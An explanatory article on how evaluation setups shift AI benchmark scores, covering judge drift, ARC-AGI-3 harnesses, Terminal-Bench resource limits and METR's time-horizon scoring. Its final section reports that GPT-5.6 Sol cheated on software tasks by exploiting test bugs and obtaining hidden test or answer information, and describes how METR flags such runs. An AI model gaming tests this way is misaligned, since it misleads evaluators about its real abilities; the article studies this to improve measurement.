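For questions with right and wrong answers, the evaluator compares the marks question by question. Suppose that 12 of 100 answers go from right to wrong and three go from wrong to right, lowering the score by nine points. If the model hadn't changed, each of those 15 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. If 12 answers changed in each direction, the score would stay the same, but 24 changes could still be more than usual for an unchanged model. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 points between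 March and June 2023, although 12.2% of its answers changed.

The set has to be large enough to detect the smallest change that matters. Sunkavalli calculated that marking the same 20 essays with the old and new judge would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions would take about 100 essays. The change in an individual essay's mark had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of judges. Even at 47 points, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, which is too large to detect a 19-point shift reliably. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points.

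Sunkavalli also had every judge mark the same 12 essays at temperature zero at three points during the study. This check revealed that Claude Sonnet 4 had become unavailable, since all 12 requests to it were rejected, but an outage is much easier to notice than a change in the marks. Temperature zero makes small changes easier to see, though rounding can still alter an answer even when the model hasn't changed.

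If a model's answers to repeated questions show a reliable difference, the provider may have changed the weights, the safety rules or the serving software, but the difference alone doesn't reveal the cause. With an open model, the evaluator can narrow down the cause by running the same questions through a second provider. If only one provider's answers change, the fault probably lies with its servers. When only one company offers a commercial model, the evaluator has to rely on that company for an explanation.

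## GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Even with a fixed snapshot and provider, an evaluator has to decide which parts of a model's earlier work stay in its context at each step of a long task. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds reasoning benchmarks, published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that differ because of this choice. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the "Standard harness" and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter harness". Both harnesses are agent scaffolds in the sense used so far, because they manage the model's context while it works.

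### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based puzzle games called environments. As the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3*, the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours at each turn and replies with one action. It can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal. Each environment has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic mechanics, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The public can play 25 of the environments. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 unpublished ones, called the semi-private set.

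The score depends on how many actions the model needs. Ten people try each environment, and the human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is h and the model takes a actions, the level's score is

min(1.15, (h / a)²)

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but ARC Prize stops the model at five times the baseline, where a level is worth 4%. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. The paper's text gives 115% as the maximum for a level, but its printed formula would allow 132% because it squares the ratio after capping it.

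Later levels count for more. In an environment with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, and the environment's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose a model completes only the first three levels and takes twice the baseline number of actions on each. It scores 25% on those levels, which carry 6/15 of the weight, so its score for the environment is 10%. The benchmark score is the average over all environments.

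A typical person scores well below 100%, partly because the baseline leaves out people who failed a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### What the model can still see

In the Standard harness, the model has no tools. It learns from a short prompt that its entire reply will be carried to the next turn, so it can leave notes for itself. In one game, Astra recorded the player's state as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". But reasoning models do most of their thinking privately before they write a reply. OpenAI examined the official setup in July 2026 while investigating the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the software discarded this private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the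 thinking behind them.

The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 grids fit within that limit. One level in the public set takes people about 50 actions. By the end of it, a model's first moves on that level would no longer be in the conversation, and neither would its notes from earlier levels unless it had copied them into more recent replies.

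The Provider Adapter harness uses two features of OpenAI's interface. One preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. The other, *compaction*, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that compaction can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed, and describes a newer system of searchable notes for its programming product.

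Forgetting lowers a model's score unusually sharply in these games. A model that has forgotten what a switch does has to press it again to find out, and the scoring formula squares the penalty for the extra actions. If it also runs out of actions on a late level, it loses the most heavily weighted levels. The same two settings would make little difference on a benchmark of separate questions, such as GPQA-Diamond, because no question depends on what the model learned from the one before.

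When OpenAI tested the two settings together on the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI reported these figures itself and has an interest in the result, since its post recommends that evaluators use its newer interface. ARC Prize's scores for Astra, published about five weeks later, are consistent with this result.

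### Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at every level of reasoning effort that the model offers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Gap (points) | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Provider Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
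| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |

The two published headline scores come from different rows, 62.7% from max effort and 99.9% from high.

ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. If results on the 55 environments are independent, the 35.9-point gap at max effort has a standard error of at most 6.7 points, so it is far too large to be chance. The six Provider Adapter scores are close enough together that their differences could be chance, and they are too close to 100% to show whether more reasoning still helps.

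With the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort. One possible reason is that a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, the model may reason briefly in private, and that reasoning is then lost. Each score comes from a single run, so this is only a guess.

In the bottom row, the score rose by 61.5 points even with reasoning set to "none". If that setting turns private reasoning off, the Provider Adapter had no reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain would have to come from compaction or some other difference between the two interfaces. Runs with only preserved reasoning or only compaction switched on would settle this.

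The Provider Adapter runs also cost less at every effort setting. They used 49% fewer tokens on the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved both ways. ARC Prize reports that with the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of game levels.

### The case for 62.7%

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies because every model gets the same minimal interface. It argues that this interface provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to decide for itself what to write down. On the same setup, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Astra's 62.7%, a few months later, is about twice Opus 5's score and eight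 times Sol's.

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. Its results table lists this score beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran with two changed settings that the other two models did not have. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared 99.9% with 7.8% without this caveat. A fair comparison would need Sol's score on the semi-private games with the same settings as Astra. The closest available figure is Sol's 38.3% on the public games.

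The table also gives each model's best score at any level of effort. TNW reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's figure for max effort. The change to 99.9% hardly affects the result, but picking the best of six single runs tends to favour a lucky run.

The claim of saturation is accurate for the Provider Adapter, where a better model could score only slightly higher. With the Standard harness, 37 points remain. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a step change but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Mike Knoop, one of ARC Prize's founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it said that saturation would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals,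 and many real problems have neither.

### The case for 99.9%

OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and it uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product. A test that removes the reasoning after every move is therefore a poor guide to what Astra can do in those products. It better indicates what a developer would get by connecting the model to a simple program that doesn't preserve the reasoning.

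The comparison with people also favours the Provider Adapter, at least in one respect. ARC Prize aims to give people and models the same test. Its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter, but they could remember why they had made their last move, which a model under the Standard harness can't do unless it wrote the reason down.

A common interface may also suit some companies' models better than others. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features already available for Claude. If it did, the July comparison between Sol and Opus 5 was less equal than it appeared, even though both models ran in the official setup. The results pages don't show how much this affected the scores.

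François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, replied to OpenAI that he rejects scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use and that weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", which he considers acceptable if the settings and cost are clearly reported. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them. That seems the right decision, because neither score can replace the other. However, a ranking by Provider Adapter scores would compare the companies' context management as well as their models.

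### Tools and the form of the input

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold in which the model can write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, then checked the predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Letting the model use code changes what the test measures, because searching a maze with a program is a different task from keeping the maze in mind.

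The form of the grid may matter as well. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one public game in several forms. When the model received the grid as raw numbers, it used between 200 and 300 actions and failed. With an image of the same grid, it needed 12 to 24 actions. Each form got a single trial on one level, so this is weak evidence, but it points against the ARC-AGI-3 paper's conclusion that perception and the interface format don't hold leading models back. The paper bases that conclusion on Claude Opus 4.6, which went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with a scaffold from Duke University. That result shows the model could succeed through the official format with enough help, but the format may still have been an obstacle without it.

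### Scaffolds on other agent tests

The gap between Astra's two scores is extreme, but scaffolds affect scores on other agent tests too. On SWE-bench Verified, the earlier example, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Epoch AI, which reported those figures, considers the scaffold the most important choice in setting up an agent test and finds that it matters more for weaker models. Scaffolds also differ in their prompts and tools, so memory alone doesn't explain the effect on that test.

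The interface can change a score even when the scaffold stays the same. Epoch cites OpenAI's report that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose by up to 3% with its newer Responses interface compared with the older Chat Completions. MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the Chat Completions standard on tau-bench, where the agent deals with a simulated user. Both figures come from the developers themselves. OpenAI writes that it previously traced surprisingly low scores on another public benchmark to software that dropped reasoning messages. The same fault could explain MiniMax's result, though Epoch doesn't give a cause.

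The gain on SWE-bench Verified may be small because the work preserves most of what the agent needs. An agent that repairs software can reopen a file to see what it has changed. In ARC-AGI-3, the grid shows where things are but not what the model has discovered about how they behave. This lack of a record is different from the memory and processor limits on the machine that runs an agent's code, which can also change a score.

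### Tuning a scaffold to the test

Anyone who can adjust a scaffold after seeing the results can keep adjusting it until the score improves. The scaffold then contains some of the answers, and the score partly measures the people who built it. ARC Prize published an extreme example, a program that replays human moves and scores 100% on the public games. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a scaffold designed to include as much human knowledge as possible scored 95.3% on the public games. A version of OpenClaw, a general agent program, scored 5.2% in May 2026 even though it had memory and could run code.

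The knowledge can also come from another model. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the public games after reading manuals GPT-5.6 had written for them. This is an interesting result about sharing knowledge between agents, but a model with a manual doesn't have to work out the rules, which is most of what ARC-AGI-3 tests.

To measure how well scaffolds tuned on some games transfer to others, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds around three public games, then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. The results were close to all or nothing. The Duke scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The paper concludes that success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. This example is less clear, because the game with the 97.1% score isn't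 among the three the paper lists as targets. The scaffold seems to have helped a great deal on at least one game it wasn't built for, and not at all on another.

Scores on public games should therefore be kept separate from scores on semi-private ones. TNW reports that Nvidia built a scaffold that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. Banwait lists Nvidia's result as self-reported and from the public games, whereas the 30.2% comes from the semi-private ones, so the difference reflects both the scaffold and the change of games. It is also unclear which set is easier. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize later called them harder in its testing policy and said it expects higher scores on the semi-private set. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's description better.

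A standard scaffold doesn't prevent developers from tuning the model itself for the test. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof that it did. On Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Astra also came out after the format was public.

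### Underestimating a model with a poor scaffold

A poor scaffold causes the opposite error, which is easy to miss because the model really does play badly. OpenAI's researchers saw that Sol spent a long time on each move and made little progress, much as ARC Prize had seen with GPT-5.5. Much of the trouble came from the scaffold, which made Sol start its reasoning afresh at every move, but an evaluator could reasonably have concluded that Sol was bad at learning from experience.

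Epoch recommends choosing the scaffold by the purpose of the test. It considers a simple common scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, usually enough for comparing models. An evaluator who wants to find out what the best systems can do needs leading products such as Claude Code, which make results harder to reproduce and require more engineering work. Adapting the scaffold to each model reduces the risk of underestimating the model, but it makes direct comparisons harder and gives the evaluator more chances to tune the setup to the test. Evaluators can limit this tuning by finalizing the scaffold on one set of tasks and then running it unchanged on tasks its builders have never seen.

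## Memory limits in a coding benchmark

The machine an agent works on can also change its score, even when the model, the scaffold and the tasks stay the same. Anthropic measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line, such as compiling a program or fitting a statistical model. Each task runs in a container with its own memory, processor and time limits. The people who contributed the tasks based these limits on their own use, and *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that some were too tight. *A²E* (2026) reports time limits from 10 to 200 minutes in version 2.1, which also has 89 tasks.

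Anthropic ran the experiment in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* after finding that its benchmark scores on its own cluster didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks had failed because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

### Guaranteed allocation and kill limit

The software that runs a container reserves a certain amount of memory for it in advance, the *guaranteed allocation*, and shuts the container down if its memory use reaches a second amount, the *kill limit*. Anthropic had set both to the figure in each task's specification. The company that runs containers for the official leaderboard lets them exceed their allocation temporarily.

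Suppose a task specifies 2 GB of memory. The agent's programs use 0.5 GB for most of an hour, then 2.2 GB for one second while installing a package. If the kill limit is also 2 GB, exceeding it ends the attempt, however close the agent was to a solution. With a kill limit of 6 GB, the agent continues working.

Coding agents often produce such peaks. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured their memory use and found that 98.5% of the bursts came during tool calls, for example when the agent ran tests or installed software. Memory use changed by as much as 2.9 GB within one second. If a task's author based the memory limit only on average use, it would be far too low.

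### Six resource settings

Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource settings. The strictest enforced each task's specification exactly, and the most generous had no cap.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score, compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
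| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

The two-point figure is the total gain minus the almost four points gained beyond three times the specification. If the extra resources had no effect, chance would still produce a difference of two points or more about 40% of the time. The evidence that errors fell over the same range was much stronger (p < 0.001).

Anthropic concludes that up to about three times the specification, extra resources make the test more stable without making it easier. It found that most of the attempts that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't on the way to a correct solution. But the published figures are consistent with half of the rescued attempts succeeding. Errors fell by 3.7 points, so that would have raised the score by about 1.9 points, which is roughly how much it rose. The p-value for this gain was 0.40,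 so the experiment could neither distinguish it from zero nor rule it out.

The pattern changed beyond three times the specification, where errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost four. Even if every attempt that no longer hit an error had succeeded, more than two points of the gain would be unexplained. Anthropic attributes the rise to approaches that only work with plenty of resources, such as installing large packages, starting many demanding processes or running tests that use a lot of memory. The tasks that improved included compile-compcert and rstan-to-pystan. The exact turning point is uncertain because it comes from only six settings and Anthropic gives no significance test for the range above it alone.

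### A lean solution or a large library

In one Terminal-Bench task, bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, including pandas, networkx and scikit-learn. This works if the memory limit is generous, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematical code themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

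A tight limit therefore favours models that write economical code by default, and a generous limit favours models that make good use of existing tools. A company that runs agents on small, cheap servers might prefer the score from the tight limit, while a company that gives each agent a powerful machine would learn more from the score under the generous limit.

The example also makes "infrastructure error" harder to define. A brief memory spike in a program that otherwise uses little memory looks like a fault in the test setup, but in bn-fit-modify the agent chose the installation that used up the memory. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, excludes runs interrupted by an infrastructure failure but counts those in which the agent itself exhausted the memory.

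An agent can plan around a memory limit only if it knows the limit. *AOS-Bench* (2026) states in its prompt that the agent has four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. The benchmark records the memory limit but does not enforce it, so an agent can exceed it without penalty.

### A smaller effect on SWE-bench

Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 problems from SWE-bench, the software-repair benchmark, with ten attempts at each problem. The score rose steadily with memory but was only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because these tasks need fewer resources.

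The paper gives no significance test for this result. With 2,270 attempts per setting, the standard error of the difference due to variation between runs is at most 1.5 points, and probably less. The steady rise makes a real effect more plausible, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

Anthropic reports other influences that it did not measure. Its staff noticed that scores varied with the time of day, and they suspect that the model responds more slowly when many people are using it. If a task has a time limit, slower responses mean the agent can take fewer steps. The number of tasks running at once, the hardware and the network speed could also affect scores.

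### Tests by other teams

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs ran a larger comparison. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), they tested 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2 with the benchmark's memory and time limits, then without them. Each model attempted every task five times in each condition. These are seven of the models:

| Score (%) | With limits | Without limits | Gain (points) |
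|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.7 | 74.2 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8 | 73.7 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 76.0 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 0.7 |

Gupta and colleagues put the gain at roughly 5 to 10 points across models, but in their results six of the 13 models gained less than five points, one gained more than ten, and the average was 5.6. Most of the improvement came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time under the limits. The paper names five of them, which together are worth 5.6 points on the 89-task benchmark, the same as the average gain.

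Removing the limits also changed some models' rankings. Opus 4.6 overtook GPT-5.3 for first place, and GPT-5.2 rose from ninth to fifth. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so chance could account for much of this change. The experiment used models from four companies, and its results support Anthropic's general finding. But it lifted the memory and time limits together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

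Buchanan and colleagues, a Stanford and Cornell team whose many funders include Anthropic, changed the time limit separately. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own scaffold. Most of that gap closed when the team allowed up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Much of Codex's advantage at the standard limit therefore came from its speed.

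At the standard limits of version 2.1, more than half of the failed attempts ended in a timeout, with the share ranging from 18% for Google's Gemini CLI to 68% for Claude Code. Buchanan and colleagues excluded attempts that ended in an infrastructure error, which made up about 27% of their raw data. That is far more than the 5.8% in Anthropic's strictest setting, but the 27% counts a wider range of faults, including failed logins and interruptions at the model's provider.

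A short time limit, like a tight memory limit, can change which skill a benchmark tests. *TML-Bench* (2026), a data-science benchmark, gives agents 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to distinguish the ability to produce a reasonable first model quickly from the ability to keep improving it.

Processor settings can cause memory errors too. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, found that one Terminal-Bench task ran out of memory because its build process ran too many jobs in parallel. Limiting the number of processor cores visible to the task solved the problem. According to Z.ai, this and other environment repairs raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. The repairs also included installing a missing program whose absence had crashed the agent, so the 5.5-point gain can't be attributed to resource limits alone.

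None of these experiments measured the effect of the time of day, but Gupta and colleagues found a likely mechanism in their logs. Slow responses and repeated requests used up time that the agent needed for the task, and running several tasks on one machine slowed their downloads. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) used OpenAI's "fast" service tier for Terminal-Bench and ran at most four agents per server. It reports the tier because the benchmark has time limits, but does not measure how much the tier changed the scores.

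### Choosing the limits

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed allocation and a separate kill limit for each task. The kill limit should be high enough to allow brief peaks but low enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic suggests a kill limit of three times the specification. It used this setup for its published Claude Opus 4.6 score, according to Buchanan and colleagues.

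This rule is weak because the amount of noise depends on how many attempts the evaluator makes. With few attempts, a kill limit that raises the score by several points could still satisfy it. An evaluator would do better to decide first how large a change is acceptable, then make enough attempts to detect a change of that size.

In May 2026, the benchmark's maintainers released version 2.1, which repaired 28 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Eight of them had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. Where a limit was too tight, the maintainers generally raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the marking program needed. Claude Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code rose by 12.1 points after all the repairs, but most of the improvement across models came from correcting tests that had rejected valid solutions.

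For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. Leading models now rarely or never reach it, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report, also ran the calibration, so Terminal-Bench 4.0 isn't independent support for the method.

### Leads below three points

Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three percentage points on agent leaderboards unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. Its reasons are that scores on Terminal-Bench varied by just under two points across the moderate resource settings, and that ordinary sampling error adds another one or two.

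The advice is sensible, but three points is too low for a general threshold. Anthropic's own experiment found a six-point difference between the extreme settings, and Gupta and colleagues found gains of up to 11.9 points when they also removed the time limits. A lower threshold might be enough for SWE-bench, where memory mattered less.

Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's published Terminal-Bench scores come from runs without the memory limits, while the other developers keep them. Qwen reports 59.3% for Qwen3.6 27B, and Anthropic reports 59.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the two models appear about equal. When Gupta and colleagues ran both without limits in the same scaffold, Sonnet scored 74.2% and Qwen 56.0%. Removing the limits accounts for about nine points of that 18-point gap, and most of the rest probably comes from the change of scaffold.

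Matching the setups doesn't make every three-point lead reliable either. Anthropic allows one or two points for sampling error, but that is enough only with far more attempts than many evaluators make. Gupta and colleagues' results, with five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, had a margin of error of about four points per score. If the errors in two such scores are independent, the scores must be almost six points apart for the difference to be clear. Comparing the models task by task would reduce the gap needed, because both face the same easy and hard tasks.

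## One set of runs counted three ways

Evaluators also have to decide how to score an attempt that passes the tests by breaking the rules of the task. METR, a non-profit, faced this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In some attempts, Sol obtained hidden information about the tests or the answer.

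METR then used the same runs to calculate Sol's *time horizon*, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, under three rules:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discarded | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and the only difference between them is how METR treated the cheating attempts.

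### From task lengths to a time horizon

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that models usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours.

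METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate. The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. From these results, METR fits a curve for the probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a task from a family of four similar tasks counts half as much as a task that is alone in its family.

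### Four attempts out of fifty

In this invented example, a model makes 50 attempts at tasks of three lengths. It cheats in four attempts, all on tasks that take people eight hours. Every attempt counts equally.

| | Cheating fails | Cheating discarded | Cheating succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute tasks | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| 2-hour tasks | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 8-hour tasks | 4 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
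| 50% time horizon | 5 hours | 14 hours | 132 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 1.7 hours |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate drops from 70% on the two-hour tasks to 40% on the eight-hour tasks, and the curve crosses 50% between them. If cheating counts as success, the model does better on the eight-hour tasks than on the two-hour ones, so the best-fitting curve falls only from 85% at half an hour to 71% at eight hours. There are no tasks longer than eight hours to pull the curve down, so it continues at the same gentle slope and reaches 50% at 132 hours.

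The 80% horizon, which METR also publishes for many models, hardly changes in the example because it falls among task lengths that the model attempted many times. Adding longer tasks would make the 50% horizon less sensitive too. Suppose the model also made ten attempts at 32-hour tasks and succeeded in two without cheating. Counting the four cheating attempts as successes instead of failures would then raise the 50% horizon only from 5.6 to 10.9 hours.

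### Why the long end is unstable

When METR tested Sol, its suite had few long tasks. The version then in use had 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). None was longer than 30 hours, so Sol's two higher horizons are well beyond the longest task it attempted. Since May 2026, METR's public chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that an estimate also needs tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR estimated 12 hours for it, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. More long tasks help. When METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

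A handful of tasks can change the result even when nobody suspects cheating. In a March analysis of the measure's assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without the publicly available tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about seven, mainly because it had scored high on RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. METR's checks found no sign that the model had memorized those tasks.

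The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, and it thinks about 80% of its estimated lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in task lengths as large as the typical spread between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the best models' horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's data are therefore much better evidence of a trend across many models than of any one model's horizon.

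### What each rule measures

Counting cheating as failure measures how often a model completes tasks by permitted means. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argues that scoring functions must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming, which supports this rule. Someone who asks for a working program has no use for one that passes the tests without working. The rule also keeps the comparison with people fair, since METR generally gives people and models the same instructions.

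The drawback is that the rule mixes what a model can do with what it tends to do. A model that cheats on a task it could have solved gets the same mark as one that could only have passed by cheating. If a test is meant to find out whether a model has a dangerous capability, underestimating that capability is a more serious error than overestimating it. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the instructions could move the horizon even if the model's ability stayed the same.

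This rule, too, depends on catching the cheating. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review the flagged runs before changing any marks. A cheating attempt they miss still counts as a success. In the invented example, missing all four attempts would raise the horizon from 5 hours to 132 hours.

Evaluators can discard the cheating attempts and measure success on the rest, but this can inflate the score. A model may well cheat more often when it is stuck, in which case discarding removes mostly attempts that would have failed. Dropping unreadable answers from a benchmark's total can inflate a score for the same reason. The argument for discarding is that a loophole is partly the evaluator's fault, like a server failure, and that a cheating attempt shows little about whether the model could have solved the task properly. This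 would justify discarding if cheating were unrelated to difficulty.

Discarding cheating attempts can also remove whole tasks. Suppose a model attempts two equally long tasks eight times each. It solves the first honestly in six attempts and fails in two, and it cheats in all eight attempts at the second. Its success rate is 6 out of 16 (38%) if cheating counts as failure and 14 out of 16 (88%) if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, the rate is 6 out of 8 (75%), but it describes only the first task. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts likewise left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper limit of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

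If cheating counts as success, the horizon measures how often the model passes the checker by any means. An evaluator who never looked for cheating would publish this figure without knowing that it included cheating. The figure can help show how vulnerable a test is, and exploiting software is a useful skill in security work. But a horizon converts success into hours of human work, and that conversion fails here because a task that takes a person 20 hours to solve might contain a loophole that takes ten minutes to find. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven full-time working weeks, but Sol's results don't show that it can do seven weeks of work.

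The choice of rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Opus 4.6, which came out in February, but the other two figures would put it far ahead. METR's standard rule seems the best of the three for a published comparison, if the evaluator also reports how often each model cheated. METR would need to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks to find out what Sol can do without cheating, because rescoring the old attempts can't show this.

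METR instead judged Sol using benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. It concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post under a non-disclosure agreement, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

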